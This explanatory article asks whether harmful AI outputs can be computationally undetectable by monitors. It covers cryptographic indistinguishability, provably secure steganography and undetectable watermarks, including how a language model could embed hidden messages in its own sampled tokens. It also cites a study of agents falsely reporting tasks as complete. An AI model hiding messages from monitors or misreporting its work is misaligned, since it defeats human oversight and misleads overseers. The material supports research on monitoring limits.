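# Whether harmful outputs can be computationally indistinguishable from benign ones to a monitor

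## What would it mean for a harmful output to be indistinguishable from a benign one?

In AI safety, a monitor is a procedure that reads an AI system's outputs while the system is in use and flags or blocks some of them. The output may be a chat reply, a piece of code, or a command that an agent (a system that acts through software tools) is about to run. Developers also test systems before release, but they can try only a small fraction of the inputs that users will later supply, so a system could pass every test and still behave badly on some rare trigger. Developers hope a monitor will catch what the tests missed.

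A monitor may let harmful outputs through because it is a poor classifier, which better training data or a larger model should improve. It may also fail because harmful outputs resemble benign ones so closely that no program with a realistic amount of computing time could tell them apart. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability and have studied it since the 1980s. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to monitoring language models. In its setting, an untrusted model answers a prompt, and an output filter reads both the prompt and the answer to decide whether to let the answer through. A separate function, the harm measure, assigns zero to a benign output and a higher number the more harm an output does. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this function during use, because it represents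 the effects the output later has in the world.

### The definition

A source of outputs is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model with a fixed prompt is a source because it computes a distribution for each successive token (a word or part of a word) and draws the token at random from that distribution.

Take a source $X$ of benign outputs and a source $Y$ of harmful ones. A monitor $D$ reads one output and returns 1 for "flag" or 0 for "pass". It can err by flagging an output from $X$, a false positive, or by passing one from $Y$, a false negative. Laur (2010), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, treats the cryptographer's problem in these same terms, as a hypothesis test with two error rates. The monitor's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags the two sources:

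$$\left|\Pr[D(X)=1]-\Pr[D(Y)=1]\right|$$

A monitor that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of benign ones has an advantage of 0.88. A monitor that flags everything or flags at random has an advantage of zero.

If $X$ and $Y$ were the same distribution, every monitor would have zero advantage. The interesting case is two sources that differ, perhaps a great deal, in a way that nobody can detect in reasonable time. Vadhan and Rosen (2006) explain in *Private-Key Encryption* that cryptographers capture this case by considering only the tests that a feasible algorithm can carry out.

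The usual definition of "feasible" relies on a security parameter $n$, a number that sets the size of a cryptographic scheme, such as the length of its secret key in bits. An efficient procedure runs in time polynomial in $n$, meaning within some fixed power of $n$ such as $n^3$, and may make random choices. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. *Computationally secure cryptography* (Wichs and Kiffer, 2017) states this formally: a function $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible if for every $c>0$ there is a size $n_0$ beyond which $\varepsilon(n)\le 1/n^c$. The function $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^2$, $1/\log n$, and a function that equals $2^{-n}$ when $n$ is even and ½ when $n$ is odd are not. The definition is this strict because a polynomial multiplied by a negligible function is still negligible, so an observer cannot build up a useful advantage by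 repeating an efficient test.

The definition now takes one line. Two sequences of sources $X_n$ and $Y_n$, one pair for each value of $n$, are computationally indistinguishable if for every efficient procedure $D$ there is a negligible function $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\left|\Pr[D(X_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_n)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon(n)$$

The condition covers every efficient procedure, including those nobody has written yet. Wichs and Kiffer prove that no efficient preprocessing of the outputs, such as having another model summarise or translate them, helps a failing monitor. If a monitor could separate the processed outputs, the processing and the monitor together would be an efficient procedure that separates the originals, which the definition rules out. Reading outputs in batches does not help either, provided that the outputs are independent draws and that an efficient procedure can generate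 both the harmful and the benign outputs. The proof replaces the benign outputs in a batch with harmful ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the flag rate by a negligible amount, and a polynomial number of negligible changes is still negligible.

The definition also requires that harm be hard to compute from the output. If an efficient procedure could compute the harm measure from the output alone, a monitor could run it and flag every output that scored above zero. Ball and colleagues likewise say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine.

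### Where the hardness comes from

Encryption is the standard example of sources that differ but look alike. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, asked for a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the encrypted text learns nothing about the message. If one of two long messages is encrypted under a short random key, an observer with unlimited time could try every key and see which message comes out. Wichs and Kiffer show that when the key is even one bit shorter than the message, such an observer can reach an advantage of at least one half on some pair of messages. The encrypted text contains information about the message, which is protected by the time it would take to extract.

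That protection rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Hard to invert means that if someone picks an input $x$ at random and publishes $f(x)$, every efficient procedure has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same value. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. But as Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains, nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and if none does, secure cryptography is impossible. A proof that one exists would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.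 Even a proof that P and NP differ might not establish that one-way functions exist, because it would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances.

Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions, and much of the theory of hidden signals relies on them. A truly random function from $k$-bit strings to $k$-bit strings is a table of $2^k$ independent random entries. For $k=128$, the table would take more than $10^{40}$ bits, which is too large to store. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to replace the table with a $k$-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute any entry quickly. An efficient examiner without the key, even one that can request the entries at any inputs it chooses, has at most a negligible advantage over guessing in telling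 the function from a random one.

Their construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient procedure can tell from a truly random one. Goldreich, in *Computational Randomness*, calls this approach to randomness behaviouristic because it depends on how the string looks to an observer with limited resources. The construction uses a binary tree with the $k$-bit key at its root. The generator stretches the key to $2k$ bits, the left half goes to the left branch and the right half to the right, and the same step repeats at every node down to depth $k$. Each bit of an input selects the left or right branch, and the string at the leaf they lead to is the function's value. One evaluation takes only $k$ steps, although the tree has $2^k$ leaves. To prove that the result looks random, Goldreich and colleagues replace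 the computed strings with random ones level by level. An examiner who could tell the finished tree from a random table would have to notice the change at some level, and could therefore break the generator. Their proof assumed one-way functions that never give two inputs the same value, but later work showed that any one-way function is enough.

Two parties who share a key can therefore make choices that look like coin tosses to everyone else but that either party can recompute.

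All of these statements describe what happens as $n$ grows, but a monitor in operation deals with a scheme of one particular size. Cryptographers can translate most such results into a concrete form, in which no procedure that runs for less than a stated time $t$ has an advantage above a stated $\varepsilon$. An attack can be important asymptotically and still be impractical at the sizes in use. In November 2026 Anthropic, the AI developer, presented an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain problems on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new US encryption standards. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, which is a serious asymptotic result. Yet the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of those standards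 would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a more damaging attack on a different scheme. This attack, found with an AI model, significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Any claim that a monitor cannot detect something therefore depends on a hardness assumption and on the size at which someone applies it.

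### A weak monitor and a hard problem

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that report a task as done when it is not, offers a clear case of a monitor that was merely weak. When language-model judges flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the best judge caught 13% of these false successes, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. The judges tended to treat an agent's confident wording as evidence of completion. A detector based on the structure of the run caught 72% at the same flag rate, with half of its flags false alarms. Those figures imply an advantage of roughly 0.67 for the detector and 0.03 for the best judge. Someone who had tested only the judge might have wrongly concluded that false successes were close to undetectable.

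Most work on building monitors assumes that problems can be improved in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, treats false-positive and false-negative rates on several kinds of traffic as quantities to minimise, and considers a cascade that pairs a probe with a language model that takes more compute to run. The probe is a classifier that reads the monitored model's internal state. This matters for the definition because two sources of outputs can be indistinguishable even when the internal states that produced them are easy to tell apart, so hardness results about outputs apply only to monitors that see nothing else.

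*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a deliberately artificial example in an appendix. Prompts ask a language model to decrypt messages without the key, and a classifier has to separate correct decryptions from random ones. A classifier does noticeably better than chance only if it can break the encryption, however many training examples it gets. The evidence that this task is hard is a reduction, a proof that any successful classifier would yield a way to break the encryption. A long run of failed classifiers would prove little by comparison, because a better classifier might still exist.

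If harmful outputs are indistinguishable from benign ones, a monitor that flags 1% of benign outputs must also flag 1% of harmful ones, give or take a negligible amount. Suppose ten outputs in a million are harmful. The monitor flags about 10,000 benign outputs and, on average, 0.1 harmful ones, and its chance of catching at least one of the ten is a little under 10%. About one flag in 100,000 is correct, so a flagged output is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. A weak but informative monitor that flagged 1% of benign outputs and 70% of harmful ones would catch about seven of the ten, and about one flag in 1,400 would be correct.

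If harmful and benign outputs come from indistinguishable sources, moving the monitor's threshold doesn't help. To catch 90% of harmful outputs on average, the monitor would have to flag 90% of all outputs. Sending the flagged outputs to human reviewers also fails if the reviewers see only the output and an efficient program could imitate their judgement, because no efficient program can tell the two sources apart.

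### Indistinguishable from what?

Indistinguishability is a relation between two sources, so a claim that some harmful output is undetectable is incomplete unless it specifies the benign source. For example, a coding assistant's harmful outputs might each contain a long string of random-looking characters. The string would be conspicuous compared with ordinary English prose, but it might not stand out compared with software that routinely contains keys, checksums and compressed data.

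The choice of benign source also determines which innocent outputs a defender would have to block. A filter can stop all harmful outputs by blocking everything, but in the cases Ball and colleagues construct, no filter can reject the harmful outputs without also rejecting innocent ones. Their result also requires the innocent outputs to be varied enough. If a system may give only one of a few fixed answers, there is little room to hide anything harmful, and a monitor can block every other output. An operator can therefore sometimes avoid a hardness result by restricting what the system may say, though this makes the system less useful.

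It is disputed whether real harm can ever meet the definition. The argument that it can draws on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking communication. Under standard assumptions, two parties who share a key can do this without any efficient observer noticing, so a harmful instruction might be hidden from a monitor in the same way. The opposing argument is that a hidden message harms nobody until a person or machine acts on it, for example by moving money or deleting files, and these actions leave traces that a monitor could observe. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the traces are recognisable as harmful and appear early enough for someone to intervene.

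## Can a message be hidden in ordinary communication without any efficient observer noticing?

Steganography can hide the existence of a message as well as its content, but only under conditions that limit how much two parties can hide and in what kind of communication. Encryption hides only the content, so an observer can still see that the parties are exchanging something secret.

### The prisoners' problem

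Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that a warden reads. If the warden finds a code or any encrypted text, both go into solitary confinement. Their messages must therefore carry the plan while looking like ordinary prison correspondence.

*New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography* (Berndt, 2017) traces the problem to the SALT II arms talks of the late 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a protocol that would let each side verify how many missile silos the other had armed without learning which ones. Simmons noticed that some encryption schemes left room for an extra message in the protocol's legitimate traffic, and that the Soviet side could have used this message to learn which silos were armed.

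In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that does not depend on which detection methods an observer happens to know. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of innocent messages and $P_S$ the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin's measure of the gap is the relative entropy,

$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A small value limits every observer, even one with unlimited computing time, because no test can have an advantage above $\sqrt{D/2}$. With a relative entropy of 0.0002, for example, the best possible test has an advantage of at most 0.01.

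The schemes that met definitions of this kind needed shared secrets of unlimited length. Cachin's own construction also assumed that innocent messages were equally likely to come in any order, which is not true of real conversations, where answers tend to follow questions.

### The channel and the warden

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's *Provably Secure Steganography* considered an efficient observer instead of one with unlimited computing power, as Goldwasser and Micali had done for encryption twenty years earlier. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's fuller 2009 version, under the same title, uses a different basic scheme.

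Their model starts from a channel, which is a probability distribution over whole sequences of documents. A document can be an email, a sentence, a network packet, an action or a pause of a certain length. The probability of each document depends on the history, which is all the documents before it. Network packets, for example, carry sequence numbers that go up by one each time. If Alice sent only packets with odd numbers, each packet would look normal by itself, but the warden would soon become suspicious. A language model also defines a channel, since it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a conversation.

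The warden in this model knows the channel distribution and can draw samples from it after any history he chooses. He also knows the hiding algorithm and chooses the messages that Alice has to hide. He lacks only the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

Hopper and colleagues define security through a game. The warden submits messages and histories and receives documents in return. All of them come from either the hiding algorithm with a randomly chosen key or a sampler that ignores his message and returns the same number of ordinary documents. He then guesses which one produced them. A system has steganographic secrecy if every efficient warden has a negligible advantage in telling the two apart.

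This is the definition of computational indistinguishability applied to ordinary communication and communication that carries a hidden message. The warden chooses the hidden messages, so if a system meets the definition, even a warden who has guessed exactly what Alice wants to say cannot tell whether she has said it. However, the warden in this game can only read messages, and the definition does not cover one who can also rewrite them in transit.

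### Hiding one bit

The basic 2009 scheme hides a single bit $m$ and needs only a pseudorandom function $F_K$ that maps a document to 0 or 1. Alice and Bob share the key $K$ and a counter $N$, which increases with every document so that each position in the conversation gets its own set of random-looking bits.

Alice draws a document $d$ from the channel, as she would for an innocent message, and computes $F_K(N,d)$. If the result equals $m$, she sends $d$. Otherwise, she draws a second document $d'$ and sends it, whatever bit it gives. Bob applies the function to the document he receives to get a bit. This method is called rejection sampling because Alice rejects some of her draws.

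To see why the warden learns nothing, suppose first that a truly random function $f$ takes the place of $F_K$. Whether $f(N,d)$ equals $m$ is then a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with which document $d$ is. Half the time Alice sends her first draw, and half the time she sends her second. Both come from the channel, so for any document $x$ and history $h$

$$\Pr[\text{Alice sends }x]=\tfrac12\Pr_{C_h}[x]+\tfrac12\Pr_{C_h}[x]=\Pr_{C_h}[x]$$

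where $C_h$ is the channel's distribution after $h$. The equality is exact. A warden with unlimited time and a complete table of probabilities would find nothing, because there is no statistical difference to find.

In reality Alice uses $F_K$, and a difference does exist, since a warden could in principle try every key. But an efficient warden who could notice the difference could be used to break the pseudorandom function. To test whether an unknown function was random or pseudorandom, someone could run Alice's procedure with it, show the resulting documents to the warden, and copy his answer. The warden would see ordinary communication if the function was random and Alice's documents if it was pseudorandom. The test would therefore have the same advantage as the warden, and it would take only slightly longer to run.

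The proof depends on Alice stopping after two draws. In the 2002 version, she kept drawing until a document gave the right bit, up to a fixed limit, and the paper stated that her output still had the channel's distribution. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) reports that this analysis was flawed. A function always gives the same document the same bit, so repeated draws shift probability from common documents to rarer ones. Suppose Alice has three possible sentences with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Two draws preserve these probabilities exactly. If she keeps drawing, the first sentence appears only about 37% of the time, and a warden who counted a few thousand sentences could notice.

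### Making the hidden bit readable

Alice's second document may carry the wrong bit, so Bob sometimes misreads her. Her first draw gives the right bit with probability ½. If it doesn't, the second draw can help only if it is a different document, in which case it gives the right bit half the time. The chance that Bob reads the correct bit is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac14\Pr[d\neq d']$$

If eight sentences are equally likely, two draws differ with probability 7/8, and the success rate is about 0.72 per sentence. With two equally likely sentences, the rate is 0.625. If only one sentence is possible, the draws never differ and the rate is 0.5, so Bob is guessing and the sentence carries no information. The rate never exceeds ¾, no matter how varied the channel is.

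Alice makes up for the errors by sending the same bit many times, with a new counter value for each copy, and Bob takes the majority. If each copy is correct with probability $\frac12+\delta$, the majority of $\ell$ copies is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\delta^2\ell}$. In the eight-sentence example, 101 copies bring this probability below one in 10,000. A 128-bit message, long enough to hold a cryptographic key, would then take about 13,000 sentences and arrive intact more than 99% of the time. Error-correcting codes, which spread the redundancy over the whole message, could in principle need only about seven sentences per bit. Dedić and colleagues put the minimum for this scheme at about five documents per bit, even on the most varied channels.

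### How much can Alice hide?

One limit is the channel's min-entropy, which is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of its most likely output. A channel with eight equally likely sentences has a min-entropy of three bits. A channel that gives one stock reply half the time has a min-entropy of one bit, however varied its other replies are.

Hopper and colleagues prove that Alice cannot hide more bits than the min-entropy allows. Suppose the most likely document has probability $1/8$ and Alice tries to hide four bits in each document, which gives her 16 possible messages. Bob must decode each document to one message, so for a given key the most likely document can stand for only one of the 16. If the messages are random, that document appears at most $1/16$ of the time, half as often as it should. A warden who chooses the messages and counts the documents will see the shortfall.

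For a language model, this limit depends on the operator's sampling settings. A model that always outputs its most probable token has a min-entropy of zero after any prompt. If the warden knows the prompt and can run the same model, any departure from the expected text exposes Alice. A model that samples from a wide range of continuations leaves much more room for a hidden message.

The number of documents Alice must draw also limits how much she can hide in each one. To hide $w$ bits, she keeps drawing documents until a function that returns $w$ bits gives the right string. To avoid the bias of the 2002 scheme, she counts how often each document has come up and feeds the count into the function, so that every draw gets fresh random bits. Each document she sends takes about $2^w$ draws, which is about a thousand for ten bits and a billion for thirty.

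Dedić and colleagues show that a cleverer algorithm would not help Alice much if all she can do is draw samples. Their bound applies to every black-box system, where Alice knows nothing about the channel except its min-entropy and what she learns from samples. If such a system is both secure and reliable, hiding $w$ bits in each document takes on average at least about $2^w/(2e)$ draws per document, where $e\approx2.72$. That is at least about 190 draws for ten bits and 200 billion for forty.

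The proof has two parts. The first assumes that Alice sends only documents she has drawn. If she makes $N$ draws in total and sends $l$ documents, she can choose among at most $\binom{N}{l}$ sequences. These must cover most of the $2^{lw}$ messages she might want to hide, so $N$ must be large. The second part deals with documents Alice invents. Dedić and colleagues construct channels in which the permitted documents look like a random subset of all possible ones. An invented document will often fall outside the subset, and a warden who holds a short description of the subset can check whether a document belongs to it.

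A sender who knows more about the channel can avoid this bound. Hopper and colleagues mention a scheme by Van Le and Kurosawa that uses specialised knowledge of the channel and arithmetic coding, a data compression technique, to hide more bits per document in some cases. A program that writes with a language model has such knowledge, because it can read the probability of every possible next token. It could encrypt the hidden message into random-looking bits and use them in place of the randomness that normally selects each token. A receiver with the key and the same model could then recover the message from the text. The min-entropy limit would still apply, but the sender would not need an exponential number of draws. A monitor's designer should therefore not rely on the sampling bound when the sender is a language model.

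### The need for a perfect sampler

Hopper and colleagues call the sampler the weakest point of all their constructions. Their proofs assume that Alice can draw documents independently from exactly the distribution the warden expects, and can return to the same point in the conversation to draw again. If Alice writes the letters herself, her first attempt will influence her second, and a real warden could exploit that. If she uses a program that imitates her letters, the scheme hides the message only among the program's letters, so a warden who can tell the program's letters from hers can detect her without attacking the key.

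Hiding messages securely requires a sampler for the channel, meaning a program that produces documents that look like ordinary communication. Hopper and colleagues point out that any secure system could itself be used as one, because anyone who had it could feed it random messages and collect the documents. For photographs or human correspondence, it's possible that nobody has an efficient program that does this well enough.

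A language model is different because it can sample its own outputs. If the innocent source is defined as the text this model would normally produce, the condition holds almost automatically, and the only remaining doubt is the quality of the model's random numbers. If people wrote the innocent text instead, the condition fails to the extent that a monitor can tell the model's writing from theirs. The theorem therefore applies best to the case that matters for monitoring AI systems, where harmful and harmless outputs come from the same model.

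### Does hidden communication require one-way functions?

One-way functions are enough for steganography at low rates, because cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from them. In the 2009 version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues also claimed that secure steganography cannot exist without one-way functions. If they were right, and one-way functions did not exist, a monitor could in principle detect hidden messages.

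The argument that such hiding requires a one-way function compares two situations. In the first, Alice hides a random message much longer than her key. The document sequence and the key together determine the message, so any given documents allow at most as many possible messages as there are keys. In the second, the documents are ordinary and unrelated to the message, which could be anything. An efficient observer who sees both the documents and the message cannot tell the two situations apart, although the first contains far less randomness. By an earlier theorem, a process whose output seems to contain more randomness than it does can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, which is enough to give a one-way function.

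Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, dispute the claim with a counterexample, a system that hides nearly as much as the channel allows and whose security rests on no unproven assumption. The system is possible because Hopper and colleagues limited the warden to polynomial time but set no limit for Alice. She can therefore use a keyed function that takes longer than polynomial time to compute, and some such functions provably look random to every polynomial-time warden.

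Berndt identifies several faults in the original proof. The proof constructs a one-way function that runs Alice's encoder, so the function is efficient only if the encoder is. The function must also be deterministic, but it sometimes returns random samples from the channel. Limiting Alice's running time fixes the first problem, and using randomised building blocks fixes the second. The remaining problem is that the construction samples from the channel, which an ordinary cryptographic function cannot do. If no efficient program can produce natural photographs, then a system that hides messages in photographs does not provide a self-contained encryption scheme.

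In a second paper, *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* (2016), Berndt and Liśkiewicz limit Alice to polynomial time as well and still find no general equivalence. They describe a channel in which every document carries a digital signature that Alice cannot produce herself. She can hide a few bits by choosing among signed documents she has drawn. To hide many more, she would have to produce signed documents she has not drawn, which means forging signatures. One-way functions are enough to build secure signatures, so a high-rate system on this channel would prove that one-way functions do not exist. For other channels, they show that one-way functions do make high-rate steganography possible.

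These objections matter less when Alice is a language model, because the model has to run in realistic time and is itself an efficient program for sampling its channel. A more direct argument then supports the original claim. If texts that hide message A and texts that hide message B both look like ordinary output to an efficient observer, they also look like each other. The system therefore also works as an encryption scheme with keys shorter than its messages, which requires one-way functions. Hiding messages in a model's own text is thus possible exactly when ordinary encryption is.

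### How secure are the assumptions in 2026?

The existence of one-way functions is still an assumption and P versus NP is still open, but AI systems resolved several related questions in the autumn of 2026. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson responded that he felt for the first time that a proof for P versus NP itself might not be far off.

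An October result, by contrast, points towards faster algorithms. The exponential time hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved it. OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential but slower than polynomial time, so it does not rule out one-way functions. It also gives no immediate way to recover keys. A cipher written as a 3-SAT formula needs variables for its internal steps as well as for the key, and a subexponential search over thousands of variables can take longer than trying every 128-bit key.

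The disproof has nonetheless affected cryptography. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on the disproof and run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices concerns the same family of problems but is impractical at the sizes in use. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that, as a result, the company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

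The attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a US signature standard, was more concrete. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that Anthropic's program recovers a working signing key for HAWK-256, a reduced size meant as a target for analysts, in under four hours on a 96-core server. Attacks on the two full sizes remain impractical, but the estimated number of operations fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for the smaller one, a factor of about four trillion, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for the larger.

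Progress in attacking RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, came mainly from better engineering. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, using a known algorithm and code that AI agents helped optimise. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the work at about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, then factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi*. RSA keys in common use have 2,048 bits, and the difficulty of factoring rises steeply with length.

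Public-key systems such as RSA and lattice schemes let people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. They matter for a variant of steganography that von Ahn and Hopper introduced, in which Alice needs only Bob's public key. The shared-key scheme relies on weaker assumptions. Alice and Bob could build its pseudorandom function from AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data under a shared key, and no known attack on lattices or factoring would help the warden.

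AI has also been used to attack AES, so far with little practical effect. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and analysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how close attacks are to breaking the full cipher. The Hacker News reports that Claude helped speed up an attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still requires encrypting an impractical number of inputs chosen by the attacker. A warden is in a worse position than that attacker because he sees only the documents Alice sends, not the function's outputs. Even if someone broke all ten rounds, Alice and Bob could switch to a different function, and outside the formal model the warden might not know which one.

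## What do undetectable watermarks show about text from language models?

A program that writes with a language model can read the probability of every possible next token, whereas Alice could only draw samples from her channel. The program can therefore calculate how much hidden information the text can carry. The clearest results that use this calculation come from research on watermarking, in which a developer hides a signal in a model's text to recognise the text later.

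Some early watermarks favoured certain words, and an observer could measure the change. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved that a developer can mark the text of any language model without any detectable change if one-way functions exist.

### What the observer may do

Their scheme has a secret key $k$, a program $W_k$ that uses the key to answer prompts in place of the original model $M$, and a detector that uses the key to recognise the answers. The scheme is undetectable if every efficient observer $D$ has negligible advantage in telling the two programs apart:

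$$\left|\Pr[D^{M,M}=1]-\Pr[D^{M,W_k}=1]\right|\le\varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, and the superscripts list the two programs that $D$ can query. The observer always has the original model for comparison. The observer can send any prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers.

Some weaker watermarks leave the distribution of any single answer unchanged but reuse the same secret random numbers for every answer. An observer who can ask for many answers can detect these, because the same biases recur, such as one towards certain first words. The observer can also ask for something with only one possible answer, and the program must then give that answer unmarked.

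### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

Christ and colleagues treat each token as a string of bits (about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens) and generate one bit at a time. If the model gives the next bit a probability $p$ of being 1, an ordinary sampler draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $u\le p$. The watermarked program follows the same rule but computes $u$ with a pseudorandom function and the secret key. To anyone without the key, $u$ looks random, so the bits seem to follow their usual probabilities.

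The key holder can recompute every $u$ and check whether the text follows it. The detector gives each bit a score of $\ln(1/u)$ if the bit is 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ if it is 0. In text unrelated to the key, the average score is exactly 1. In watermarked text, a 1 appears only when $u$ is below $p$, so $u$ tends to be small and the score high. The average becomes

$$1+\ln 2\cdot H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice in bits. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average score is 1.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, it is about 1.06, and if the choice is certain, it is 1 and the bit says nothing about the watermark. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities.

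The small excesses add up over a long text. Suppose each bit has an average entropy of 0.1, or 1.7 bits per token. Over 100 bits, about six tokens, the expected excess is 7, while chance alone moves the total by about 10. Over 10,000 bits, about 600 tokens, the expected excess is 693, and chance moves the total by about 100. To make errors negligible, the proof has the stricter requirement that a text of $L$ bits contain a total entropy proportional to $\lambda\sqrt L$.

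Each answer also needs its own sequence of numbers, which the detector must be able to identify from the text alone. The program therefore begins each answer with truly random choices until they add up to $\lambda$ bits of entropy. It then computes the sequence by feeding this opening and the position of each later bit into the pseudorandom function. The text does not mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible endpoint.

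Two answers share their numbers only if they have the same opening. The $t$-th answer repeats an earlier opening with probability at most $(t-1)2^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda=128$, the chance of any repeat among a million answers is below $10^{-26}$. If no opening repeats, every $u$ comes from a new input to the pseudorandom function, so an observer who noticed the watermark could be used to break that function.

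### Why entropy and limited time are both necessary

The entropy requirement applies to each particular answer, not to the model's average. An answer with probability $q$ has an empirical entropy of $-\log_2 q$, so an answer the model gives once in 1,024 attempts has ten bits. Christ and colleagues describe a model that almost always stops immediately but occasionally writes a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet nearly all its answers have too little entropy to carry a watermark.

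No scheme can undetectably mark answers with low empirical entropy. At most $2^t$ answers to a given prompt have an empirical entropy of $t$ bits or less. For any key, the detector must reject almost all ordinary text, so a program that marks these answers has to produce the few accepted ones more often than the unmarked model would. An observer can detect the difference by counting how often each answer appears. There are at most 1,024 answers to count when $t=10$, but there could be more than $10^{30}$ when $t=100$.

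An observer with unlimited time could also detect the watermark by collecting a moderate number of answers from both the watermarked program and the original model, then running the detector on them with every possible key. With the correct key, the detector would flag many of the watermarked program's answers and almost none of the original model's. This difference disappears only if the key is a long list of random numbers and the program never reuses any of them.

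### A code that looks random

The 2023 watermark is fragile because its detector needs a long enough stretch of unaltered text. If someone changes a word in the opening, the detector computes the wrong numbers for all the text that depends on that opening. An error-correcting code would help, but its redundancy creates a pattern that an observer might see.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes whose pattern is visible only with a key. Their starting point is a standard assumption called learning parity with noise. Take a public table $G$ of random bits with $n$ rows and $g$ columns, and a random string $s$ of $g$ bits. Each row selects some of the bits of $s$ and adds them modulo 2 to give one output bit. A fixed fraction of the $n$ output bits are then flipped at random:

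$$x=Gs\oplus e$$

where $e$ marks the flipped bits. Without the flips, ordinary linear algebra would recover $s$. The assumption is that with them, no efficient procedure can tell $x$ from a random string, even given $G$.

If nobody can recognise $x$, neither can the intended receiver. Christ and Gunn therefore choose $G$ so that certain small groups of output positions always contain an even number of 1s before the flips. These groups are called sparse parity checks, and they form the secret key. If each group has $t$ positions and the flips affect a fraction $\eta$ of the bits, a check still holds with probability

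$$\frac12+\frac12(1-2\eta)^t$$

For a random string, each check holds with probability one half. With 10% of the bits flipped, a check on three positions holds 76% of the time, and a check on 14 positions holds 52% of the time. The receiver counts how many of several thousand checks hold.

Larger groups make the signal harder to detect through the noise, but smaller ones make it easier for an observer to try every possible group and see which checks hold too often. Christ and Gunn let the group size grow with the logarithm of $n$, so this search takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than the exponential time that cryptographers usually want.

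To watermark text, the program replaces the sampler's random bits with the codeword. Where the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the text matches the codeword exactly. A bit that the model gives probability 1 doesn't depend on the codeword, so it matches only half the time, by chance. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the decoder treats mismatches from both predictable words and later edits as errors. Given enough entropy, the signal survives random changes to any fixed fraction of the bits below one half.

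Anyone with $G$ can embed this signal, but only someone who knows the parity checks can detect it. A monitor that knows the method and even the embedding key could therefore still be unable to detect the signal.

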